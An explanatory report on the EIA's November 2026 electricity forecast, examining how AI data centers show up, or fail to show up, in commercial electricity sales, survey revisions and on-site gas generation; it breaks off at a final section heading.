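# Commercial electricity sales and AI data centers in the EIA's November 2026 outlook

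## What EIA forecast in November 2026

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, publishes a monthly forecast of energy supply, demand and prices through the end of the next calendar year. EIA released the November 2026 edition of this forecast, the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), or STEO, on November 10. It forecast that commercial customers would buy 1,557 billion kilowatthours of electricity in 2026, which is 54 billion kilowatthours more than the record set in 2025 and slightly more than households would buy.

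EIA's commercial customers are businesses and institutions that do not manufacture things, such as offices, shops and schools. They also include data centers, the buildings that house computer servers and their cooling and power equipment. In March 2026 EIA attributed much of the recent growth in electricity demand to commercial and industrial customers. Commercial sales are a loose measure of how much power AI needs, because they also include sales to every supermarket and university in the country. Many people use them as a measure anyway because AI companies are building data centers quickly.

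EIA states at the front of each full edition that, by law, its data and forecasts do not need approval from any other federal official. It completed the November edition on November 5, when its newest monthly statistics, in the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), ran through August. The 2026 figure therefore combines about eight months of reported sales with about four months of estimates. The reported sales may still change, because EIA treats its monthly sales data for 2025 and 2026 as preliminary.

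### Units and definitions

A kilowatthour is the energy that a 1,000-watt appliance, such as a small space heater, uses in one hour. The average American household bought 10,457 kilowatthours in 2024, according to EIA. National totals are in the billions of kilowatthours (BkWh). One BkWh equals one terawatthour, the more common unit outside the United States.

Developers usually describe data centers and power plants in gigawatts, which measure the rate of electricity use at a given moment rather than the energy used over a year. Dividing annual electricity use by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load, the constant demand that would add up to the same annual total. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 BkWh a year. Actual demand varies around this average. Commercial customers bought 336 BkWh in the first quarter of 2024 and 403 BkWh in the third, when air conditioners were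 running.

The figure of 1,557 BkWh counts sales to ultimate customers, meaning electricity that utilities and power marketers sell to whoever actually uses it. EIA divides these sales into four sectors:

- **Residential:** households.
- **Commercial:** nonmanufacturing businesses and institutions, including data centers.
- **Industrial:** mainly factories, along with mines, farms and construction sites.
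- **Transportation:** mainly electric railways and transit systems. This sector is tiny, at about 7 BkWh a year.

The sellers themselves decide which customers are commercial and which are industrial, and they do not all use the same rule.

Total electricity consumption is the sum of sales and what EIA calls direct use. Direct use is electricity that commercial and industrial sites generate and use themselves, such as power from a paper mill's own generator, plus transfers to adjacent facilities for which no revenue information exists.

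### Sales by sector

The 2026 sector forecasts in the table appeared in *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the November release. The report also gives total US consumption for 2025, 2026 and 2027, but a unit error makes each total ten times too small. As printed, household use alone would be more than three times the national total. The table corrects the error.

| | 2025 (BkWh) | 2026 forecast (BkWh) | 2026 as average load (GW, calculated) |
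|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1,503 | 1,557 | 178 |
| Residential | about 1,520 (calculated) | 1,546 | 176 |
| Industrial | about 1,050 (calculated) | 1,061 | 121 |
| Transportation | about 7 | about 7 | 1 |
| Total sales | about 4,080 (calculated) | about 4,171 (calculated) | 476 |
| Direct use | about 135 (assumed) | about 135 (calculated) | 15 |
| Total consumption | 4,216 | 4,306 | 492 |

The 2025 industrial figure is an estimate, calculated backward from the 1.2% growth that EIA forecast for 2026 in its October edition, as reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). The 2025 residential figure is total 2025 consumption minus the other sectors and direct use, assuming direct use was the same in both years. Either could be off by several BkWh. The commercial figures do not depend on these estimates.

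EIA forecast that commercial sales would rise by 54 BkWh, or 3.6%. That increase equals a constant load of about 6.2 GW over the year, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors running continuously. It would supply about five million homes at average 2024 usage.

Total consumption rises from 4,216 to 4,306 BkWh, an increase of 90 BkWh, or 2.1%. The commercial sector accounts for about 60% of the increase, well above its 36% share of consumption. Because the published totals are whole numbers, the sector's true share of the increase could be anywhere from 58% to 62%. Households account for roughly two thirds of the remaining 36 BkWh and industry for roughly one third.

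### Generation, consumption and sales

News reports on the forecast give several different national totals for 2026, often described as records. A December report by EconoTimes (2026) leads with the almost 4,390 BkWh that EIA expects power companies to generate. The report by 吳 leads with total consumption, which is more than 80 BkWh lower. Both numbers come from EIA, and they do not conflict because they measure electricity at different points between the power plant and the customer.

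The overview table in EIA's April 2025 forecast lists every component, which makes the steps easier to follow. The table below shows its 2024 values beside the 2026 values from the November forecast. EIA has since revised the 2024 values slightly, so they are included to show the arithmetic, not to measure growth.

| Step | 2024, April 2025 edition (BkWh) | 2026, November 2026 edition (BkWh) |
|---|---|---|
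| Generation by the electric power sector | 4,151 | almost 4,390 |
| Plus generation at industrial and commercial sites | 153 | about 150 (calculated) |
| All generation | 4,304 | 4,539 |
| Minus losses, after adding net imports | 207 | 233 (calculated) |
| Total consumption | 4,097 | 4,306 |
| Minus direct use | 136 | about 135 (calculated) |
| Sales to ultimate customers | 3,962 | about 4,171 (calculated) |

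The electric power sector consists of companies whose business is selling electricity. Total generation also includes electricity that factories and, to a much smaller extent, commercial sites generate themselves. In 2024, the United States imported 14 BkWh more electricity than it exported, and 220 BkWh was lost on the way to customers.

Most of that is lost as heat in wires and transformers, but the line also includes timing differences between surveys and estimation error. Subtracting this line leaves total consumption, and subtracting direct use from that leaves sales. The calculated direct use for 2026 is close to the 136 BkWh that EIA reported for 2024, which is some evidence that the November figures are consistent with each other.

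EIA's generation totals cover only plants of at least one megawatt. It lists smaller solar systems, such as those on rooftops, separately. When a shop gets part of its electricity from panels on its own roof, it buys less, and commercial sales fall by that amount.

How fast demand appears to grow in 2026 depends on which total is used. Power sector generation rises 2.7%, and all generation rises 2.6%, from 4,425 to 4,539 BkWh. Consumption rises only 2.1%, because the gap between generation and consumption widens by 24 BkWh.

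The commercial sector's extra 54 BkWh is 60% of the increase in consumption and 47% of the increase in all generation. The comparison with consumption is better because consumption and commercial sales both measure electricity that reached a customer.

### EIA's reasons for the increase

EIA attributes the rise in generation in 2026 to growing demand from the commercial sector and a hot summer. The report by 吳 credits the rise in consumption to AI data centers and electrification but leaves out the weather. This omission matters because the summer was extreme.

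EIA tracks the need for air conditioning in cooling degree days, which measure how far and for how long temperatures exceed 65°F. A day that averages 80°F adds 15 cooling degree days. EIA expects the 2026 total to be 10.4% higher than in 2025.

The electricity data reflect the heat. EIA reported that net generation in August was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, compared with the 2.7% increase it expects from power companies for the full year. EEI (2026), the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, reported a record week of 100,996 gigawatthours (about 101 BkWh) during a heat dome around the Fourth of July, roughly 22% above a typical week. The record week averaged about 600 GW. Power plants that burn natural gas also set a summer record, which EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026) links to heat and commercial demand.

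A hot summer raises residential electricity sales the most, but it also raises commercial sales because offices and shops use more air conditioning. In 2024, households bought 37% more electricity in the third quarter than in the fourth, while commercial customers bought 16% more and industry 7% more.

Cooling degree days fell 5.8% in 2025, so part of the growth in 2026 is a rebound from a milder year. Weather almost certainly accounts for some of the 54 BkWh increase, but EIA's summary does not quantify its share. The mild winter months reduced sales, since heating needs for the year fell 7.6%, but commercial sales peak in summer.

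EIA expects growth to slow in 2027, with total consumption rising 1.5%, or 64 BkWh, to 4,370 BkWh and generation rising 1.2%. It expects commercial and industrial customers to keep using more electricity, while a milder summer reduces household use and offsets part of the gain. It forecasts a 5.9% drop in cooling degree days.

In its October outlook, EIA forecast that commercial electricity use would grow 2.8% in 2027 and industrial use 2.7%, according to Enerdata. Applying those rates to the November figures for 2026 gives 2027 sales of about 1,600 BkWh for the commercial sector and about 1,090 BkWh for the industrial sector. These estimates combine figures from two editions, though EIA's national growth rates barely changed between October and November.

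Together the two sectors would add about 72 BkWh, more than the national increase of 64 BkWh. A small decline in residential sales would account for the 8 BkWh difference, as EIA's explanation suggests. Commercial sales would then grow by about 44 BkWh, or 5 GW of average load, despite weather that reduces them.

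## How data centers are counted in commercial electricity sales

EIA collects its sales figures from the companies that sell and deliver electricity, not from their customers, so a data center's consumption is counted in the national total as part of one seller's commercial sales in one state. The companies report on three forms. The company counts in the table come from a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official daily journal.

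| Form | Who files it | Sales data reported |
|---|---|---|
| EIA-861M (monthly) | About 650 companies, mostly larger ones | Sales by sector and state |
| EIA-861 (annual) | About 1,735 larger companies | Sales by sector and state |
| EIA-861S (annual, short form) | About 1,692 small sellers | Total sales, with no split by sector |

### From the meter to the form

A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 74,400 megawatthours in July. Its utility assigns the account to one of EIA's four sectors, in this case commercial. By August 31, the utility must report to EIA its revenue, megawatthours sold and number of customers for each sector in each state it serves. The commercial total includes the data center's 74,400 megawatthours along with the electricity used by every office, school and shop the utility serves. The law requires the report, and a company that misses the deadline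 risks a civil penalty of up to $13,273 a day.

By April 30 of the following year, the utility also files the annual form, which would include the data center's full-year consumption of 876,000 megawatthours, or about 0.9 BkWh. The form also breaks sales down by balancing authority, the organization that balances supply and demand in a given part of the grid.

Neither form has a line for data centers, so nobody can calculate their total electricity use from these reports. EIA has designed a separate pilot survey of data center operators to collect this information. Meanwhile, EIA publishes most company-level reports, so the sales of individual utilities offer some clues. EIA's *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024) reports that commercial sales in Virginia rose by 14 BkWh between 2019 and 2023. EIA traced most of the growth to one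 utility, Dominion Energy Virginia, and noted that 94 new data centers had connected in the state since 2019. Data centers very likely caused most of the increase, but EIA inferred this from the location and timing of the growth and did not measure their electricity use.

### Commercial or industrial

In the current instructions for the annual form, EIA describes the commercial sector as "nonmanufacturing business establishments," including hotels, restaurants, retail stores, schools, street lighting and "crypto mining and data centers." The industrial sector covers manufacturing, construction, mining, irrigation, fishing and forestry. EIA gives nearly the same list in its 2026 instructions for the monthly form, which also place chargers for commercial vehicles in the commercial sector.

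The mention of data centers is new. EIA named neither data centers nor cryptocurrency mines in its 2022 instructions for the annual and monthly forms. It added both when it renewed the forms in 2026, but did not list the addition among its changes. In the Federal Register notice, EIA proposed to end a survey of solar panel shipments and to cover more power plants. *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026), which EIA filed in March to justify the surveys, also lists new questions about reserve power and clearer wording on outages. Neither document mentions the sector definitions.

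EIA probably meant the addition as a clarification, since it already treated data centers as commercial customers in its 2024 article on Virginia and other states. The new wording could still affect the statistics. If a seller now reclassifies a data center from industrial to commercial, commercial sales rise and industrial sales fall even if electricity use does not change.

The new wording on the annual form probably took effect around the end of July 2026, since EIA had asked for a three-year extension and the renewed form expires on July 31, 2029. In October, EIA reported that commercial sales in August were 5.1% higher than a year earlier and industrial sales were 1.5% lower. Reclassifying customers from industrial to commercial would produce this pattern, but one month is weak evidence. Industrial sales fell by only about 1.4 BkWh, while commercial sales rose by about 7.3 BkWh. Commercial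 sales had also grown 3.3% in the first half of the year, before the change.

The instructions do not settle every case, because the seller classifies its own customers. According to a note to the sales table in EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), sellers may classify customers by industry or by size. The industry method uses the customer's code in the North American Industry Classification System, which sorts businesses by what they do. Data centers are commercial under this method because they do not manufacture anything. The size method uses the demand or usage limits in the seller's rate schedules. A utility could have one schedule for all customers above a certain size and report everyone on it as industrial, which would put a large data center in the same sector as a steel mill.

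EIA's rules therefore allow sellers to file a large data center as industrial. Its forms and notes do not identify any site where this has happened, and the sector totals would not reveal one. The state figures suggest the practice is not universal. In North Dakota, commercial sales grew by 37%, or 2.6 BkWh, between 2019 and 2023. EIA attributes that growth to large computing facilities, so sellers must have filed at least some of them as commercial. The same reasoning applies to Virginia, and to Texas, where commercial sales grew by 13 BkWh. If sellers elsewhere file some data centers as industrial, commercial sales understate the sector's electricity use by an amount that nobody can calculate from these forms.

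Some errors also arise because power companies lack complete information on all their customers. EIA's *Technical notes*, which explained the agency's methods when the monthly form was still called EIA-826, gave this as the reason the commercial and industrial definitions were "somewhat nebulous." For example, a utility might not know that a tenant has filled a warehouse with servers.

### Cryptocurrency mines

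A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that earn digital currency by competing to solve mathematical puzzles. It uses electricity much as a data center does, because its machines run continuously and need cooling. EIA's current instructions place these sites in the commercial sector. Until 2026, the instructions did not mention cryptocurrency and listed "mining", meaning the extraction of minerals, under the industrial sector, so an electricity seller could have been unsure which sector to report one under.

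Cryptocurrency mining uses enough electricity to matter to anyone who uses commercial sales to measure AI. In its request for approval of a *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities Survey*, EIA estimated in early 2024 that mining used as much as 2.2% of US electricity. That share of 2023 consumption is about 88 BkWh, or about 6% of commercial sales if all of it were in the commercial sector. The true figure is probably lower, because 2.2% was the top of EIA's range and some sellers may have reported mines as industrial customers.

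EIA wanted to survey 82 cryptocurrency mining companies every month because it knew of no other comprehensive and timely source on their electricity use. It had already tried to collect information on data centers through its survey of commercial buildings, but voluntary participation did not work. Mining can also grow and shrink quickly, since owners can move their machines to places with cheaper electricity. In states that have both cryptocurrency mining and many AI data centers, such as Texas, a change in commercial sales can therefore come from mining.

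### States where customers choose a supplier

In much of the country, one utility both supplies and delivers electricity. Some states let customers buy electricity from a competing supplier, while the local utility still delivers it over its own wires. When a data center does this, the supplier and the utility both report on it, so EIA needs a way to count its electricity only once.

EIA does this by having companies report different kinds of service separately:

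- **Full service:** a utility that supplies and delivers the electricity reports the sale in Part A.
- **Energy only:** a supplier that sells the electricity but does not deliver it reports the sale in Part B.
- **Delivery only:** the utility that delivers another company's electricity reports the megawatthours in Part C.
- **Bundled service from a retailer:** a retailer that charges the customer for both energy and delivery reports the sale in Part D. Nearly all of these companies are in Texas.

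EIA adds Parts A, B and D to get total sales. It leaves out the megawatthours in Part C because the supplier has already reported them in Part B, but it needs the revenue from Part C to calculate the total the customer paid.

Parts B and C describe the same electricity from two sides, so they should match, but they do not always. To study the problem, EIA asked companies between December 2024 and February 2025 whether delivery utilities could report how much they deliver for each supplier. Most could. In interviews, companies expected the work to take one or two hours, while answers to a written survey ranged from two to 240 hours. EIA did not list a requirement to report these amounts among its changes to the forms in 2026.

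The two companies also classify the customer separately. A supplier could file a data center as commercial while the delivery utility, which may group its customers by size, files it as industrial. Because EIA takes sales from Part B, the supplier's classification would normally determine the sector. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 861*, a guide from a group that republishes the annual data, notes that EIA also adds state-level adjustments under a dummy company number. These adjustments improve the state totals but do not belong to any real seller.

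### Estimates for sellers outside the monthly sample

The three forms cover about 3,400 companies, of which only about 650 report monthly. The statistical part of EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) explains how the agency chooses them. Almost all investor-owned utilities report monthly, as do all retail power marketers and all federal utilities that sell to final customers. EIA includes city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives only if they are above a size threshold. The monthly reports usually cover more than 80% of sales in each category that EIA publishes.

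EIA estimates the rest with a regression, a statistical method used here to find the typical relationship between a company's sales this month and its sales in the latest annual survey. For example, if the reporting companies in a region sold 5% more to commercial customers this July than in their average month in that survey, EIA would estimate July sales of about 10,500 megawatthours for a small cooperative that averaged 10,000 a month in the survey. EIA repeats the calculation every month for each sector and region, and also uses it to replace missing or faulty reports.

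This works well when small sellers grow at about the same rate as large ones, but a new data center can make a small seller's sales grow much faster. If the 100-megawatt site from the earlier example opened in the small cooperative's territory, the cooperative's actual July sales would be about 85,000 megawatthours, eight times the estimate. EIA would not see the difference until the cooperative filed its annual report.

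Sellers with annual sales under 200,000 megawatthours file a short form that does not split sales by sector. EIA estimates the split and collects the full form from each of these sellers only once every eight years. Few large data centers are probably missed this way. A constant load of 23 megawatts uses 200,000 megawatthours in a year, so a seller that gained a large data center would soon have to file the full form. Together, short-form sellers account for about 2% of US sales.

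EIA designs the monthly sample so that the standard error of each state's sales in each sector is below 1%, which gives the estimate roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within 1% of what a complete count would give. The target covers only sampling error, not mistakes such as a seller reporting the wrong number or putting a customer in the wrong sector.

Once the annual survey is final, EIA adjusts the monthly figures to match it. For each state and sector, it divides the survey's annual total by the sum of the twelve monthly figures and multiplies each monthly figure by the result. If the survey found 2% more commercial electricity sales in a state than the monthly reports had, EIA would raise each monthly figure by 2%. This adjustment can change a year's reported growth rate long after people have started using it.

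### How the 2025 figure rose from 1,486 to 1,503

The 2025 total was raised twice to reach the current record of 1,503 BkWh. The first published total was 17 BkWh lower (DiSavino, 2026, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, Reuters).

| Date in 2026 | 2025 commercial sales (BkWh) | Growth from 2024 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, forecast | 1,486 | 2.4% |
| Early March, annual statistics | about 1,493 (calculated) | 2.9% |
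| August 26, monthly table | 1,493 | 2.9% |
| November 10, forecast | 1,503 | 3.6% |

The March figure follows from the 2.9% growth in commercial sales that Enerdata reported from an EIA press release. EIA publishes monthly sales data about two months late, so in early February it would still have been estimating December sales. It had the December reports by March, when the total rose by about 7 BkWh. December alone probably does not explain the whole increase. Reported commercial sales that month were 122.5 BkWh, so EIA's earlier estimate would have had to be about 115 BkWh, less than customers bought in December 2024. Corrections to earlier months may explain some of the increase.

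The total then stayed the same until at least August 26. At least part of the second increase, which was almost 10 BkWh, was in the monthly data by October 23, when EIA reported August 2026 commercial sales of 150.6 BkWh and growth of 5.1%. Those figures imply that sales in August 2025 were about 143.3 BkWh. The figure for that month was 142.3 BkWh in the August 26 table.

The annual survey almost certainly caused the change. Under EIA's timetable, the final annual data are ready on August 31, between the two dates. The size of the change also fits this explanation, since the figure for August 2025 rose by 0.7% and the full year by 0.6%, as they would if every month were multiplied by a similar ratio.

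The October figures imply that EIA also raised its estimate of industrial sales in August 2025, from 94.5 to about 95.1 BkWh, and its estimate of total sales by about 0.5%, so sellers did not simply move customers from the industrial to the commercial sector. The annual survey included sales that the monthly figures had missed. New data centers served by sellers outside the monthly sample could account for some of these sales, and so could ordinary reporting errors, which EIA asks companies not to correct in later monthly reports. EIA's published totals do not separate these causes.

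Together, the two increases raised growth in commercial sales for 2025 from 35 BkWh to 52 BkWh. Because of them, mixing figures from different forecasts can overstate growth in 2026. Subtracting February's figure for 2025 from November's forecast of 1,557 BkWh for 2026 gives growth of 71 BkWh, but EIA forecast growth of 54 BkWh.

### How growth from 2019 to 2023 rose from 14 to 47 BkWh

An earlier revision, to 2023 sales, was larger. In a June 2024 article, EIA reported that commercial sales in 2023 were 14 BkWh, or 1%, above their 2019 level. Its current table shows 1,361 BkWh for 2019 and 1,408 BkWh for 2023, a difference of 47 BkWh. If the 2019 figure has not changed, EIA has raised its 2023 figure by about 33 BkWh, or 2.4%, from about 1,375 BkWh.

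Commercial sales were 1,391 BkWh in 2022. The early figure for 2023 implied a drop of about 16 BkWh, but the revised final figure shows a rise of 17 BkWh. Someone using the early figure in mid-2024 to look for the effect of data centers would have seen commercial sales barely above their level before the pandemic.

The timing again points to the annual survey, because EIA wrote the article before the final 2023 results were due. It is unclear why the survey differed so much from the monthly reports. Sellers may have reclassified some industrial customers as commercial, or the monthly reports may have missed sales. In the note to its current table, EIA warns that reclassification can change commercial and industrial sales from one year to the next. In the final data, industrial sales fell by 11 BkWh between 2022 and 2023 while commercial sales rose, which is consistent with some reclassification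 but also with a weak year for manufacturing.

Comparing the industrial figure for 2023 before and after the revision would help settle the question. If it fell by about 33 BkWh, sellers mostly moved existing customers from the industrial to the commercial category. If it barely changed, most of the additional electricity had not been counted before. EIA gives no breakdown in the article or the table, so the split between the two is unknown.

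The growth estimate depends on where the additional 33 BkWh came from. If it came from customers that sellers had counted as industrial in 2019, growth on a consistent definition could be as low as 14 BkWh. If the monthly reports had omitted it, growth was the full 47 BkWh. Even then, the figure covers all commercial customers and includes the recovery from the pandemic, when commercial sales fell to 1,287 BkWh.

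Both revisions raised sales for the most recent year. In a May 2026 article on Virginia, EIA charted final annual data for 2019 through 2024 next to preliminary monthly data for 2025. If the annual survey raised Virginia's sales as it did the nation's, the chart understated growth in 2025. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, however, and a future survey could lower a preliminary figure. A 2.4% change to the 2026 forecast would be about 37 BkWh, more than two thirds of the growth EIA expects for the year.

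### The gap between generation and consumption

Some of the electricity that power plants generate never appears in any sector's sales. On the annual form, each utility adds up the electricity it generated or bought, subtracts what it sold, gave away or used itself, and reports the remainder as losses. The remainder includes electricity lost as heat and anything "unaccounted for." If a utility delivered power to a data center but left it out of its sales, the missing megawatthours would be counted as losses.

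Nationally, EIA measures generation through a separate survey of power plants, so any unreported sale widens the gap between generation and consumption. In the November forecast, that gap grows by 24 BkWh, from 209 BkWh in 2025 to 233 BkWh in 2026. The increase might be data center electricity that the sales figures miss.

Physical losses explain part of the gap between generation and consumption. If losses grew in step with generation, which EIA expects to rise 2.6%, they would increase by about 5 BkWh. But heat losses in a wire rise with the square of the current, so the increase could be about twice as large, or 11 BkWh. A drop in net imports could also widen the gap, because imports add to consumption without adding to generation.

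Billing periods strongly affect the sales figures for single months. EIA instructs sellers to report the electricity that customers used between the first and last day of the month, but the note to its sales table warns that sales come from bills covering 28 to 35 days, some of which fall outside the month. When August is hotter or milder than July, sales and generation can therefore change by different amounts. In August 2026, generation rose 6.8% from a year earlier and sales only 4.6%, a difference equal to about 9 BkWh. EIA also based those August sales on an incomplete sample, which it supplements for its more detailed monthly publication.

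Most of the billing effect cancels out over a whole year. If bills lag by half a month, annual sales cover electricity used from the middle of one December to the middle of the next. That total differs from calendar-year use only by the growth between the two half-Decembers, about 3 BkWh when sales rise 2%.

The most important explanation is probably the annual survey. The 2025 figures in the November forecast reflect its results, while the 2026 figures still depend on monthly reports and forecasts. The early figures for 2025 give a fairer comparison:

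| | Generation (BkWh) | Consumption (BkWh) | Gap (BkWh, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as of February and March 2026 | 4,430 | 4,195 | 235 |
| 2025, as of November 2026 | 4,425 | 4,216 | 209 |
| 2026 forecast, as of November 2026 | 4,539 | 4,306 | 233 |

At a similar stage, the 2025 gap was almost the same size as the 2026 gap is now. It shrank by 26 BkWh when EIA raised consumption by 21 BkWh and lowered generation by 5 BkWh. EIA also revised total sales for 2024 upward, from 3,962 BkWh in the April 2025 forecast to 3,975 BkWh in the final data. The early consumption and generation figures for 2025 come from releases a month apart, but using the August sales table gives nearly the same gap.

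The wider gap in 2026 therefore seems to come mostly from comparing finished with unfinished data. Some of the missing electricity may well have gone to data centers, since commercial sales made up nearly half of the increase in the 2025 sales total after August. EIA updates its monthly estimates when new annual data arrive, so it may already have corrected part of the 2026 shortfall. If the next annual survey raises commercial sales by the same 0.6% as the last one, 2026 commercial sales would be about 10 BkWh above the forecast of 1,557.

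## Data center electricity that commercial sales leave out

Later surveys can add sales that the monthly reports missed, but some data center electricity never enters the sales figures because nobody reports selling it. This can happen when a data center gets its power from a plant on or beside its site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

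Developers choose on-site generation mainly for speed. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 report from the data firm Cleanview, Thomas puts the wait for a grid connection in Virginia's main data center district at up to seven years. He estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so developers accept less efficient generators if they arrive sooner.

What EIA records depends mostly on whether anyone reports revenue for the electricity and whether the plant connects to the grid.

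### Generators that the data center owns

Commercial sales leave out the electricity a data center gets from its own generators, because no sale takes place. That electricity is direct use under a note to the electricity overview table in EIA's August 2026 forecast.

That treatment works only if EIA knows about the plant. Older instructions for Form EIA-923, EIA's survey of power plants, appear in its *Electric Power Surveys*. They require a plant to report only if it has at least one megawatt of capacity and the plant or its host facility connects to the grid. If EIA still applies this rule, a data center with no grid connection does not have to report its generators, and their electricity would be missing from generation, direct use and sales. A data center with even a small grid connection would have to report its generators if they total at least one megawatt.

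The largest known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It began bringing mobile gas generators to its Colossus site in Memphis in June 2024 and had the first group of AI chips running by early September. By mid-2026, according to Thomas, its two Colossus sites in and around Memphis had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines in operation. Some of the turbines ran without permits, and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) describes the legal battles over them as ongoing.

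At 80% of capacity, those turbines would generate about 10.5 BkWh a year. In August, EIA expected all U.S. commercial sites to generate 17 BkWh in 2026, only 1 BkWh more than in 2025. If that total included 10.5 BkWh from Colossus, all other commercial sites combined would generate only 6.5 BkWh. Commercial sites generated 16 BkWh in 2024, when xAI was just starting to install turbines, so a drop that large is implausible. Either the turbines run far below capacity, or EIA counts much of their output somewhere else or not at all.

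At Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center built for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe completed ten gas turbines in January 2026 with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. The turbines let the site start training AI models before its full grid connection was ready. At 80% of capacity, they would generate 2.5 BkWh a year. If the site later replaces that electricity with grid power, annual commercial sales will rise by 2.5 BkWh even though the data center uses no more electricity than before.

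### A power plant next door

Power from a neighboring plant counts as direct use only if "revenue information is not available," so two data centers with the same physical setup can appear in different columns.

Suppose a gas plant sends most of its output to the grid and the rest over a private line to a neighboring data center. The plant reports all of its generation to EIA. If its owner also reports the revenue and megawatthours from the data center on a sales form, EIA counts that electricity as a commercial sale, even though it didn't travel over a utility's wires. If the owner reports no revenue, EIA counts the same electricity as direct use. If the plant serves only the data center and neither site is connected to the grid, the older reporting rule would leave the plant out entirely.

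Some of the largest planned projects will not affect the 2026 figure. The developers of Homer City, a 4.5-gigawatt gas project in Pennsylvania, expect it to produce its first power by 2027. As of mid-2026, they had not announced a main tenant.

### A third party that sells power on site

Some data center companies have an energy company build their power plants. Williams, a pipeline operator, is building two 200-megawatt gas plants for Meta's campuses in New Albany, Ohio. In mid-2026, Thomas expected both to be in service by the third quarter.

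If Williams charges Meta for electricity, the sale probably counts as commercial under EIA's rules. The instructions for the annual sales form, EIA-861, define the buyers in this category as customers "purchasing electricity for their own use and not for resale," and require electric power producers and energy service providers to file.

However, EIA seems to have had solar panels in mind when it wrote its rules for on-site sellers. The form has an ownership code, "Behind the Meter," for companies that own a system and sell all its output to the home or business that hosts it. EIA describes these systems as "usually photovoltaic" and assumes the customer has a net metering agreement, which gives credit for surplus power sent to the grid. A gas plant that serves only a data center would have no such agreement. The code for independent power producers also fits poorly because it describes companies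 that sell into the wholesale market.

A gas plant operator could therefore conclude that the form does not apply to it. If the operator reports its generation but no sale, the electricity should appear in EIA's data as direct use. If it reports neither, EIA has no record of the electricity.

Power from an off-grid plant can still count as a commercial sale if a utility bills the customer for it. At Meta's data center in El Paso, Enchanted Rock is to build a 366-megawatt plant from 813 small gas generators. The plant will run off the grid for its first five years. Meta arranged the project with the local utility, El Paso Electric, which would report a commercial sale if it bills Meta for the power.

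Even if it files correctly, a new seller may not appear in the totals until its first annual report, because EIA bases its monthly estimates for companies outside its sample on past sales.

### The size of direct use

Direct use has barely changed in recent years. The 2024 figures below come from EIA's April 2025 forecast, and the others come from its August 2026 forecast.

| BkWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
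|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at industrial sites | 137 | 138 | 138 | 139 |
| Generation at commercial sites | 16 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Direct use | 136 | 137 | 138 | 141 |

The November forecast implies about 135 BkWh of direct use in 2026, or 3% of total consumption. Rounding could change this number by 2 or 3 BkWh in either direction, which may explain the difference from August.

Most direct use is at factories. According to EIA, many manufacturers, especially pulp, paper and lumber mills, generate their own electricity, mostly with systems that also produce useful heat. Some sell part of that electricity, which helps explain why on-site generation is larger than direct use.

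EIA does not split direct use by sector in these tables. Commercial sites produced 16 BkWh in 2024, only about 10% of on-site generation. Even if they used all of it themselves, that would be 12% of direct use. The commercial share could be somewhat higher, because direct use also includes transfers from neighboring plants owned by power companies.

Adding direct use to commercial sales would be a poor way to count self-powered data centers, because most direct use is at paper mills and other factories. The year-to-year change in direct use is not a much better measure. In April 2025, EIA forecast 140 BkWh of direct use for 2026, including 18 BkWh of generation at commercial sites. By August 2026 it had lowered both forecasts, even though data center companies were installing gas plants quickly during that period.

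### On-site capacity in operation and planned

Private trackers give a better idea of how much on-site power data centers have, although most of the capacity they list does not exist yet. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation and about 114 gigawatts planned. The research firm BloombergNEF compiled the figures from permits, news reports and company announcements.

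The table compares three US counts. The August count is from Martos (2026) at Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants. Newsroom America's figures for operation and construction come from Cleanview, which also produced the mid-2026 count.

| Gigawatts | Operating | Under construction | Permitted, announced or otherwise planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 85.8 |
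| Martos, August 2026 | not given | 16.9 | about 172 (calculated) |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | 4.9 | 15.8 | more than 94 (calculated) |

Only the capacity in the first column can affect electricity use in 2026. It was 4.9 gigawatts at the most recent count, about 4% of the more than 115 gigawatts that developers have announced. Martos counts more planned capacity, partly because her total includes any gas plant whose main purpose is to supply data centers, whether the plant is behind the meter or elsewhere.

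The increase from 2.0 to 4.9 gigawatts in about five months probably overstates how much developers built. Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the previous report and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Quadrupling the earlier 1.1 gigawatts under construction would give 4.4, but the later count is 15.8. Cleanview had meanwhile switched to tracking each generating unit separately, so some of the difference may come from the new method.

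Trackers also find plants late. Thomas cites a gas plant at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, which is one of the largest in operation but started up with almost no media coverage.

Much of the planned capacity may never run. More than half of the data center projects that Martos tracks have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and almost a quarter have no planned start year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that BloombergNEF's count of planned capacity had reached 126 gigawatts, but the rush had produced some "phantom projects and long-shot pitches." Permits and fuel supply are obstacles even for well-funded projects. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to a 2.45-gigawatt plant for Oracle and OpenAI. In mid-2026, Thomas thought that total operating capacity at the end of 2027 could be between 5 and 13 gigawatts.

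### How much growth the 2026 figure could miss

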